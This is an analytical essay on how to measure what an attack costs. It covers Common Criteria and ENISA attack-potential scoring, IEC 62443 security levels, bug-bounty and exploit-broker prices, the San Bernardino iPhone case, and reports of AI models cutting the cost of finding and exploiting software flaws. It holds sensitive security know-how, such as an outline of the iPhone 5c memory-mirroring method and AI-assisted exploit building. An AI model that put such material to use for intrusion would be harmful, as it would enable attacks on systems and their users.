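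The internet company Cloudflare at first doubted that attackers could use Heartbleed to get private keys, so it set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to steal its key. Two people succeeded on the first day, one with about 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000, or roughly 2²¹ and 2¹⁷. By NIST's table, recovering a 2,048-bit RSA key by factoring would take about 2¹¹² operations. A longer key would not have stopped the Heartbleed attack, because the server was leaking pieces of its memory.

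Strong parts can't make up for a weak one, since an attacker takes the route that requires the least work. Web browsers, for example, trust a built-in list of root certificates, each of which can be used to authenticate any website. If 99 roots have 128-bit keys and one has an 80-bit key, an attacker can forge the weak root's signature and impersonate any site. Valsorda therefore warns that logins and signatures become safe only when no vulnerable root remains. Even when an attacker has to break two 128-bit ciphers one after the other, the work adds up to only 2¹²⁹ operations, a gain of one bit.

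### No hardness assumption for a company network

Cryptographers build on hardness assumptions, which are claims that precisely stated problems, such as factoring the product of two large random primes, cannot be solved with a feasible amount of computation. For many designs, they can also prove that anyone who breaks the design could solve the underlying problem with little extra work. (RSA falls slightly short of this, since nobody has proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring.) Researchers can then concentrate on a few problems, and their failed attempts to solve one are evidence that the designs based on it are secure.

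A company network consists of thousands of programs, settings and people, and it changes every week, so it doesn't give analysts a fixed problem to study as a cipher does. Outsiders can't lawfully attack it without permission, so the evidence comes from a few paid testers, and what they learn about one company may not hold for another. The network also has to let employees in, so there is always a working route to the data, and an attacker only has to take over an employee's access to use it.

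A network has no equivalent of key length. A cipher's designer can offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's budget by adding 20 bits to the key. A security manager can hire more guards, install updates faster and require a second proof of identity at login, but there is no known rule for how much these measures raise the attacker's cost.

Mathematical proof can help secure some parts of a system. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification, which rules out many classes of programming error, including the kind behind Heartbleed. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and covers only the kernel, so it does not stop a bribed administrator from copying files.

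## Security levels defined by the attacker's skill and means

The owner of a company network can specify which attackers it should keep out, even though a network has no key length. Two widely used schemes do this by grading attackers instead of setting an amount of money. Common Criteria, an international standard for testing computer security products, gives each attack a score called its attack potential. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, describes attackers of increasing ability and matches a security level to each. RAND's security levels for AI developers do the same.

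### Scoring an attack

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a licensed laboratory tries to break a product and scores the attacks that work. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), uses five factors:

- **Elapsed time** covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- **Expertise** is general skill. A layman has none, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies when an attack needs expert skill in quite different fields, such as chip manipulation and cryptography.
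- **Knowledge of the target** is inside information about this product. It ranges from restricted (shared with partners under a confidentiality agreement) to critical (known to a few individuals).
- **Window of opportunity** is the access the attacker needs, in time or in number of copies of the product.
- **Equipment** is standard if anyone can get it easily, specialised if getting it takes some effort, and bespoke if it is custom-made, very expensive or subject to controlled distribution.

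| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, up to | 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

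The developer chooses in advance which of five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5, the product should pass. The product fails if even one working attack has too low a score.

| Lowest score of any working attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
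| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

Suppose an office encrypts its traffic with a small box that anyone can buy. An attacker buys the same model, measures tiny changes in its power consumption, and works out how to extract the secret key. The score builds up as follows:

1. The work takes three weeks, for 4 points.
2. It needs an expert, for 6 points.
3. The expert uses a specification that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, for 3 points.
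4. The attack needs an hour with the victim's own box, which counts as easy access, for 1 point.
5. Power-analysis tools are specialised equipment, for 4 points.

The total is 18, so the attack needs Moderate potential, and the box passes VAN.3 but fails VAN.4. If the specification leaks onto the internet, the score falls to 15 and the result stays the same. If somebody then finds a way to take the measurements with standard equipment, the score falls to 11 and the unchanged box no longer meets VAN.3.

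The manual's worked example shows that a plausible protection can be weak. Users choose a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. An attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking the terminal. There are 5,026 allowed four-digit numbers, so the attacker finds the right one after about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this with standard equipment, and the attack scores one point.

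An attacker has a roughly even chance of succeeding within the 42 hours and would need about 84 hours to be certain of success. Both times fall in the same row of the table, so the score does not specify a probability of success. The manual leaves attacks that depend on unlikely luck to the evaluator's judgement.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Evaluators of smart cards, such as bank cards and the chips in passports, use a different table. CESTI LETI, a French testing laboratory, gave several reasons for this, including that attack methods develop very quickly and that powerful attacks are "not necessarily 'costly'". The EU's version is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

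ENISA's method scores each attack in two phases. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds, which is assumed to produce a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of a different attacker who follows that script on another card. The evaluator adds the two scores. A card needs at least 16 points for Basic resistance, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High.

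Here are two invented attacks with the same total.

| Factor | Attack A, finding | Attack A, repeating | Attack B, finding | Attack B, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 weeks: 3 | Half a day: 3 | 2 months: 5 | Half an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Multiple experts: 7 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Cards used | 5: 0 | 1: 0 | 20: 1 | 1: 0 |
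| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 20 | 2 |

Both attacks score 22, so either would leave the card with Enhanced-Basic resistance. Attack B is harder to obtain as long as the inventors keep their methods secret. Once somebody publishes the scripts, anyone with an ordinary computer and card reader can carry out attack B in half an hour, while attack A still requires some training and costly tools. ENISA's price guide lists specialised equipment at €10,000 to €200,000.

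The repeating score is the points equivalent of marginal cost. An issuer with millions of cards in use needs to know it, but a certificate that gives only the combined level does not show it. In the worst case, every card contains the same master key and the attack's inventor has already extracted it. The script then includes the key, and repeating the attack scores zero points under ENISA's method.

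Publication can also lower the finding score. When a laboratory develops a new type of attack, the time and expertise it spent count toward the score only until a date set by the certification body. After that, evaluators treat the technique as standard practice. ENISA describes the assumption that attackers fully share their scripts as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

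### Four levels for industrial plants

IEC 62443 covers the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It defines four security levels, here called IEC levels, by describing the attacker.

| IEC level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
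| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The help pages of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, describe the attackers at levels 2 and 3. A level 2 attacker could be any internet user without detailed knowledge of the plant, and often runs automated tools against many plants at once. Level 3 attackers are experts, including companies, who develop targeted attacks for profit. The software company itemis describes level 4 as protection against state-level attackers.

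Engineers divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar risks, and conduits, the communication links between them. They use three kinds of security level. The target level is the level a zone needs, set by a risk assessment under part 3-2 of the IEC 62443 series of standards. The capability level is what a system can provide when properly configured. The achieved level is what the installed system provides. Part 3-3, which lists the technical requirements, defines capability levels but leaves target and achieved levels out of its scope, according to iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019).

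Each of these is a vector of seven numbers, one for each "foundational requirement". A waterworks might have these values for the zone that controls its pumps:

| Foundational requirement | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Use control (what each user may do) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| System integrity | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 2 | 1 |
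| Restricted data flow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The supplier's system falls short of the target on integrity, so the owner has to add protection from elsewhere. The system can identify each user individually, but the operators all share one account, which lowers the achieved level for identification to 1.

The vector lets an owner spend money where it matters. A low level for confidentiality seems reasonable because pump speeds are hardly secret, but attackers can combine weaknesses across the seven rows. If passwords cross the network unencrypted, an intruder can read one and log in, so the pumps are only as safe as the confidentiality level allows.

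### Attacking a product or checking a list

The two schemes produce very different evidence. A Common Criteria laboratory attacks the product, with access to the design documents at the higher levels. For the highest level, ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new smart-card chip, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip.

That is still much less effort than a determined attacker might put in. Evaluators often estimate what the final steps would require instead of carrying them out, and they extrapolate when an attack would take longer than their schedule allows. The developer can dispute the score, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree. A pass means only that competent people with a few months found no attack below the threshold. At VAN.1 the evidence is weaker still, because evaluators search only for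 publicly known weaknesses.

An IEC level normally requires no such attack. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes a series of requirements that bring a system to one of the four levels. PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)* explains that an owner complies by mapping the relevant requirements onto the parts of the plant, with "requirement enhancements" for higher levels. For example, part 3-3 has these rules on how a system identifies its human users:

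| IEC level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identify and authenticate all human users |
| 2 | Also identify each user uniquely |
| 3 | Also require a second proof of identity from untrusted networks |
| 4 | Also require a second proof of identity on every network |

All four measures are sensible, but levels 3 and 4 differ on this requirement only in whether staff inside the plant also need a second proof of identity. An inspector can confirm that they do, but will learn very little about whether a state's intelligence service could get in, for example by bribing an operator. A plant meets the requirement at each level by having the listed measures, and nobody has to show that they would stop the attacker described at that level.

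Working from a list makes sense because an owner can't let testers freely attack a running refinery, where a mistake could injure people. The list also tells suppliers what to build, and two inspectors using it should reach the same answer. Part 4-1 of the series requires product developers to run penetration tests, but those tests don't decide which of the four levels a product receives. Some users of the standard also claim less for the levels. PLCnext's *Security levels* calls them a level of confidence and "a qualitative degree of security". On that reading, level 3 means more protection than level 2, and the attacker description mainly helps the owner choose a target level.

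This defence is adequate for buying equipment, but it doesn't support the claim that a plant at level 4 would withstand an attack by a state. To test that claim, someone would have to use a state's means to attack plants built to level 4 and report how often the attacks failed.

### Adding grades together

Common Criteria scores are mathematically weak because they add points for grades on an ordinal scale. "Layman", "proficient" and "expert" are in order, but the scale doesn't measure the distance between them. Adding points assumes that these distances are known and that a point means the same in every factor. In the *CEM:2022* table, the step from proficient to expert is worth 3 points, the same as a second month of work. This equivalence is a judgement, and another committee could reasonably have decided otherwise.

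The smart-card committee's scoring table can reverse the order in which the general table ranks two attacks. Suppose an expert needs three weeks to find one attack, and a merely proficient person needs three and a half months to find another. Both use public information and standard equipment, and both attacks are equally trivial to repeat. The general table gives the expert's attack 10 points and the slower one 16, which rates the slower attack a whole class harder. The smart-card table gives the expert's attack 11 points and the slower one 10, which makes the expert's attack the harder one. The two tables serve different products and may need different weights, but a score can't be interpreted without knowing which table produced it.

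The score for time also stops rising after six months. An attack that takes a layman ten years scores 19, the same as one that takes seven months, and a product vulnerable to either would fail VAN.4.

The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven". It lets evaluators choose intermediate values and tells them to seek guidance from the evaluation authority, because the numbers may need adjusting for the technology. It argues that the table can't cover every circumstance but should give a better indication of resistance. That is a reasonable argument for using the table to compare similar products under one authority. The thresholds have also needed repairs. An earlier edition had no row for a score of exactly 25, according to Common Criteria's *Final Interpretation for RI # 156* (2005).

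The smart-card method handles chains of flaws less well, because it barely considers attacks with several parts. Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association that sets standards for secure chips. In a presentation titled *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) criticised the method as "applied in places it was never intended to be used" because there are no accepted alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks on cards, while the main danger to connected devices is a remote attack that scales to many of them.

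His example is an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor, which combined four flaws. ENISA's rule is to score the whole attack path once. If one expert with standard equipment needed two months to identify all four flaws, identification would score 11 points. If a proficient person with standard equipment could then repeat the attack in half a day, that would add 7 points, for a total of 18 and Basic resistance. Scoring the flaws separately, at 6 to 8 points each, would count the same expert four times and give 24 to 32 points for identification alone, enough at the upper end for High resistance.

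Neither answer is satisfactory, because the lower one ignores the difficulty of finding four flaws that work together. *CEM:2022* also warns of the opposite error, since several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination. O'Donoghue's group plans a rating method suited to software attacks.

### A skilled attacker with little motivation

Each IEC level combines means, resources, skills and motivation in one description, as though the four always increased together. A former control engineer at the waterworks who is mildly annoyed with the company and has one free evening has the skills of level 3 but the motivation of level 2. An owner who sets the target by motivation will choose protections meant for attackers with generic skills, and the engineer may be able to get past them in that one evening.

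Low motivation makes an attack less likely and may limit how long the attacker persists, but it doesn't make the attack itself harder. Common Criteria separates likelihood from difficulty better. *CEM:2022* includes motivation in its general definition of attack potential and discusses what it implies about the likelihood of an attack, the value of the asset, and the effort the attacker will spend, but the points table leaves motivation out. A developer considers motivation when choosing the level, and the evaluator then scores the attack without regard to it.

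The points can still greatly overstate the effort an attack would take the engineer. An attack that needs an expert with sensitive knowledge of the system scores at least 13 because most attackers would have to obtain both the expertise and the knowledge, but the engineer already has them.

### A novice with an AI agent

An AI agent that can find and exploit flaws lets a novice do work that used to need an expert. The security company Forescout judged that inexperienced attackers could do such work with the AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models are more capable.

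*CEM:2022* gives a principle for this case but no points value. It states that the factors can partly replace one another, and that tools others have created and distributed freely may need little expertise to use. An agent would then count as equipment, and the score would depend heavily on the kind of equipment. Suppose an agent could guide a layman through the attack on the encryption box in one day.

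| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without an agent | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | VAN.3 |
| Layman, agent with controlled distribution | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 | VAN.2 |
| Layman, agent on public sale | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | None |

An agent that its developer supplies only to selected customers fits the definition of bespoke equipment. When the developer releases the agent to everyone, the product loses another 3 points and fails every level. A company's release decision can therefore make a certificate based on the expertise factor out of date.

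ENISA's definitions are also hard to apply when an attacker uses an AI agent. They class an attacker who follows existing procedures as proficient and one who adapts them or invents new ones as an expert, but an agent may do the adapting for a person who understands none of it. To score such an attack from evidence, a laboratory would have to give novices the agent or run the agent alone, because its usual testers are experts and can only guess how a layman would manage.

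A plant's IEC level doesn't fall when a new AI model appears, because a plant that met the level 2 list of requirements still meets it. But the attackers that level 2 describes, who have simple means and generic skills, can now do much more. The owner can respond by repeating the risk assessment and raising the target level.

Evaluators have begun to consider the problem. The February 2025 draft of the second version of ENISA's smart-card rules lists no AI agent among its typical tools. The final version has applied since 16 December 2025, according to the agency's page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024). The programme of the International Common Criteria Conference, ICCC (2026), included several sessions on certification in the age of AI. It also mentions a revision called CC/CEM 2026, but doesn't indicate whether the points for expertise will change. ICCC's *Evaluation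 of AI-Based Technology (C31c)* (2026) describes a separate international project, ISO/IEC 25959, which applies attack potential to products based on deep learning. In that project, the AI is the product under attack, not the attacker's tool.

O'Donoghue's presentation of May 2026 comes closest. It lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the things that affect how much time an attacker needs to find a flaw and build an exploit, and treats expertise separately. If the agent only saves time, the encryption box keeps VAN.3 because the attack still needs an expert and scores 14, but the box loses VAN.3 if the agent also replaces the expert.

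## Exploit prices and bug bounties as measures of attacker cost

Common Criteria laboratories score attacks in points, but the exploits used in many attacks also have a price in dollars. Many software companies run bug bounties, standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Brokers also buy exploits, mainly to resell them to governments. If these prices measured the attacker's cost, a defender could estimate it without a laboratory or a committee's points table.

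### The unclaimed reward

Under Schechter's standing reward, a developer that stops getting reports infers that finding another flaw probably costs more than the reward. His precedent was the company RSA, which offered prizes for factoring its challenge numbers. Nobody claimed the top prize, $200,000 for a 2,048-bit number. Factoring that number would cost vastly more than the prize, so the inference was correct but the prize gave only a very loose lower bound on the cost.

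For ordinary software, the inference depends on six premises:

1. People who could find a flaw know about the offer and can get the product.
2. They search whenever the reward exceeds what a flaw would cost them to find.
3. Anyone who finds a flaw would rather sell it to the developer than use it or sell it elsewhere.
4. Finders trust the developer to pay them and not to sue them.
5. The developer examines what they send.
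6. The product stays the same after they have searched it.

A fixed reward can be expensive for the developer, so Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed one that starts low, rises until somebody claims it, and then drops back to its minimum. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this as a Dutch auction in reverse, because a single buyer raises a very low price until a seller accepts, whereas the seller in an ordinary Dutch auction lowers a very high price until a buyer accepts. A tester who already has a flaw can earn more by waiting, but gets nothing if somebody else reports it first.

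In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $250 and rises by $1 an hour. (The paper says $1 a day, but its sums use hours.) After 32 days without a report it stands at $1,018, and the developer advertises the fact. The most the developer can expect to spend is

r·t + v·R₀

where r is the rate of increase, t the length of the programme, v the number of flaws reported, and R₀ the minimum reward. Over five years with 40 flaws, that comes to $43,800 + $10,000 = $53,800. A constant reward of $20,000 would cost $800,000 for the same 40 flaws. The cheaper scheme also supports a weaker claim, because the advertised figure falls back to $250 after every report.

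Schechter mainly wanted to help customers compare products. A developer could show that its product was harder to break than a competitor's by paying $100 for a flaw in the competitor's product while its own $250 reward went unclaimed. The comparison would hold until the competitor found and fixed the flaw.

### Other reasons for silence

Testers pay for a search whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a search costs $30,000 in labour and finds a flaw 80% of the time. An attacker with the same skills pays $37,500 per flaw on average. A tester also has to be first, because bounties usually pay only once. Apple, for example, rewards only the first complete report of an issue. If the tester expects a rival to get there first half the time, the chance of being paid falls to 40%, and the reward has to reach $75,000 before the search is worthwhile. A $60,000 reward could therefore go unclaimed even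 though a flaw costs an attacker only $37,500. Ozment would keep the exact number of testers secret to stop them from colluding on price, so a tester couldn't easily learn that nobody else is looking.

Sellers may also have buyers who pay more than the developer. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes governments, including that of the United States, as major buyers of flaws for offensive use, at high prices. Schechter argued that anyone who bought a flaw cheaply on the black market could resell it to the developer at a profit, so the developer would eventually hear about it. As Ozment pointed out, this fails if the flaw is worth more on the black market than the developer's reward, or if the finder prefers to use it. A finder can even sell the flaw twice, first to the developer and then to criminals, who can use it until the repair comes out. Ozment suggested withholding part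 of the reward if attacks appear before the repair, but conceded that this only reduces the problem.

Legal risk kept some sellers away. The Register (2005) reported that the security researcher Greg Hoglund abandoned a planned auction site, zerobay.com, a few days before it was due to open because he was worried about liability. *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) suggested that legal threats probably distorted the market enough to make its prices hard to use as data. Formal bounty programmes have since reduced this risk for people who sell to the developer.

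A period without flaw reports can also end because the product is used in new ways. Ozment noted that developers often receive many reports just after a release, when customers start running the product in settings that no tester tried. He also considered an objection from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who suggested that flaws may be scattered at random, with none easier to find than the rest. If so, a tester could withhold a flaw while the reward rose, with little risk that a rival would report it first, and a long period without reports would be weak evidence that few flaws remained.

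Apple's experience shows that a lack of reports is hard to interpret. Apple (2025) announced in October that nobody had yet demonstrated broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts or a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which screens the applications that Mac users install. On Schechter's argument, Apple could have advertised this as proof of strength. Instead, it raised the rewards to $1 million for iCloud and $100,000 for Gatekeeper to encourage more research, which is sensible if too few people have been looking.

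### Advertised maxima and recorded payments

The same announcement doubled Apple's top award to $2 million. To earn it, a researcher must take over a device remotely with a zero-click attack, one that requires no action from the user. Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, and for finding flaws in test versions can bring the total above $5 million. An attack that needs one click from the user earns up to $1 million, four times the earlier maximum.

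The price depends heavily on how far an exploit gets. Apple offers $10,000 for running code inside the part of the Safari browser that displays a malicious web page. The reward rises to $300,000 for escaping from that part to the rest of the user's system, and to $1 million for reaching the kernel, the core of the operating system. A price for "a browser exploit" therefore means little without the stage the exploit reaches.

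Google's highest offer is $1.5 million, up from $1 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It is for a zero-click attack that survives a restart and targets the Titan M security chip in Google's Pixel phones. Brokers offer more. In April 2024, Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone, up to $5 million for one on an Android phone, and up to $3.5 million for an attack through Safari.

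| Buyer | Highest advertised price | Recorded payments |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | Over $35 million to more than 800 researchers from 2020 to October 2025, including several awards of $500,000 |
| Google | $1.5 million | $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025 |
| Crowdfense | $7 million for an iPhone attack | None published |

The Google total comes from heise online's *Google*, which reports that the company paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024. Researchers earned an average of about $23,000 each from Google in 2025, and about $44,000 each from Apple over more than five years. Google's largest single reward in 2025 was $250,000, according to a news item reposted by Fixed Intel.

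These averages mix minor flaws with serious ones, so they don't show that a zero-click attack is cheap. A recorded payment of $500,000 for a working attack puts a rough upper bound on what an attacker needed to spend on it. But an advertised offer of up to $2 million that nobody has accepted supports at most a lower bound, and only if all six premises hold.

### Why a price is not a cost

A sale can take place at any price between what the exploit cost the seller and what it is worth to the buyer. A researcher who spent $60,000 finding a flaw will accept $2 million from an agency that values it at $3 million. The agency's valuation depends on how many targets it has, how reliably the exploit works, and how long the exploit is likely to last.

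Doubling the chance that each use exposes the flaw halves the exploit's value, as with the thief in Schechter and Smith's model, but the exploit is no easier to build.

Many buyers demand exclusivity by contract for the same reason. If several groups use the same flaw, one of them is more likely to get caught, and then they all lose it. An exclusive exploit therefore costs more than a shared one, but the higher price doesn't reflect any extra research.

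Exploit prices also depend on buyers' budgets. In September 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for the best phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, although phones had not suddenly become a hundred times harder to break. Software companies have their own reasons for setting prices. Apple tells researchers that its rewards change with its security and privacy goals. In 2025 it reduced the rewards for some kinds of attack because criminals and spies rarely use them, a reason that has little to do with what the attacks cost to develop.

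Apple estimates that the spyware chains it sees in real attacks on iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop. If so, its $2 million award may not cover the cost of building one from scratch, and would mainly attract people who had already done much of the work.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock it, then dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside party sold the FBI a way to unlock the phone.

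The price is usually given as $900,000, a figure Senator Dianne Feinstein mentioned at a hearing in May 2017. FBI director James Comey had implied a higher amount in April 2016, when he said the bureau had paid more than he would earn in the rest of his term. Reporters calculated that as at least $1.3 million. A federal judge later allowed the FBI to keep the price secret, so the $900,000 figure still rests on Feinstein's remark, not a published price.

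In September 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, opened the same phone model with about $100 worth of parts. He removed the memory chip, copied it, tried a few passcodes, then restored the copy to erase the phone's record of the failed attempts. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. At the same speed, a six-digit code could take nearly six months.

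The $100 covers only the parts. Skorobogatov had spent about four months developing the method, and that labor would cost about $67,000 at an assumed salary of $200,000 a year. Once he had the equipment and knew how to use it, opening another phone would take a few days and very little money. The FBI also had reason to pay more than a researcher would, because it had only one phone and a soldering mistake could have destroyed the evidence.

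Even so, the FBI's payment was at least ten times the minimum cost of opening an iPhone 5c. Outside experts had publicly suggested copying the memory chip before the FBI bought its method, but Comey had replied that it didn't work. When a buyer wrongly dismisses a cheaper method, the price it pays overstates the minimum cost of the attack.

### AI and the cost of a single flaw

In 2026 AI developers began to publish what it costs to search for flaws with a model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. They ran many copies of it, isolated from the internet. Each copy searched a different file in a program's source code for a vulnerability and ran the program to test possible vulnerabilities. Another copy then checked the reports.

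A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections, and there were several dozen others. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, cost about $10,000 and revealed several flaws, including one that was 16 years old.

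The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If each run costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a flaw, an even chance of success takes 693 runs, or about $14,000, and a 90% chance takes 2,302 runs, or about $46,000. (One success in a thousand runs is weak evidence about the true rate, so both amounts are rough.)

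A thief would need more than these searches produced. The OpenBSD flaw crashes a machine but doesn't give an attacker access to it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The published costs also leave out staff time and payments to the contractors who checked serious findings by hand.

Mythos Preview improved most at turning known flaws into exploits, which is a separate task from finding them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Those exploits attacked the engine on its own, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview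 to find a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), mostly on tests of building exploits.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made flaws cheaper to find. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, so more spending could explain much of the increase. In curl, a file-transfer library whose maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools, the model found only one minor flaw. To measure the change in cost, someone would have to give an older and a newer model the same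 budget on the same code and count the real flaws each found.

CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* agrees that the model lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, mainly by replacing labour, but argues that the leading intelligence services have probably had similar abilities for years. On that view, the model saves the most money for attackers who previously could not afford specialists.

### What happened to the bounties

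Companies that buy reports of flaws soon saw the effects of cheaper searches. By March 2026, Google's Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The team was also using its own AI agents to find flaws. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

Google then cut some rewards and raised others. SecurityWeek reported that the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome fell to $500, with higher payments for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit, and that researchers found some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. A complete attack on Chrome still earns up to $250,000, and the top reward for the Titan M chip rose by half. Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, which was a record year.

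These changes are consistent with ordinary flaws becoming cheap while complete attacks stay expensive. But the fall to $500 doesn't measure how much the cost of finding a flaw has dropped. Google's agents now find many of the same flaws, so an outside report is worth less to the company regardless of what the reporter spent on it.

The flood of reports has also made it harder to assume that the developer examines what people send. On 1 October, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because most of the growing number of automated reports were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). During the suspension, a lack of reported flaws in most of that software is not evidence that it is hard to attack.

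Since June, Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* reports that the limit blocked submissions from Bynario, a seven-person security company. The delayed findings included a Mac exploit worth $200,000, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). Apple began reviewing Bynario's work after the *Financial Times* asked about it. In the meantime, an outside observer of the bounty would not have known that a working attack existed.

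### Entering a price in an attack budget

An analyst can still use an exploit price as one line in the budget for an attack. Crowdfense's April 2024 offer of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit suggests what an attacker without one might have paid. The broker would have added its margin. It might also have refused to sell to anyone but a government, so a criminal group with $10 million could have had enough money but no seller.

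The exploit also gets the attacker only as far as one employee's phone. To steal a company's model weights, the attacker would still have to choose the right employee, get from the phone to the computers that hold the weights, and copy a very large file without being stopped. Each step needs its own line in the budget. If the attacker is a state that already has a suitable exploit, the budget should include only the marginal cost of using it.

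## Mathematical models of the time and effort to compromise a system

An exploit price covers only one step of an attack. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate the time or effort a whole break-in takes. They have borrowed mostly from reliability theory, the branch of engineering that predicts when machines and programs will fail. A reliability engineer can report that a pump runs for an average of 4,000 hours between failures. The security equivalent would be the average effort an attacker spends before getting in.

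### Effort in place of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues compared security with reliability. A security breach corresponds to a failure and a vulnerability to a fault, but time has no good counterpart in security. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Attackers may do most of their work on a different system, and offering a bribe takes almost no time, although a larger bribe is more likely to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, a quantity meant to combine the attacker's money, hours, skill and experience.

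If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success must spend the effort at which R(e) falls to 0.1. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort if the system has held out so far.

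The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate λ, which gives the exponential distribution R(e) = exp(−λe). If the mean effort is 100 hours, an attacker has a 39% chance of getting in within 50 hours, a 50% chance within 69 hours, and a 90% chance within 230 hours. An attacker who has failed for 200 hours still has a 39% chance of getting in during the next 50, because past effort doesn't change a constant hazard rate.

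This is often reasonable for software failures, which depend on what inputs happen to arrive. Littlewood and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt it for deliberate attacks:

- Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as they run out of good ones.
- They learn from failed attempts, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody knew.
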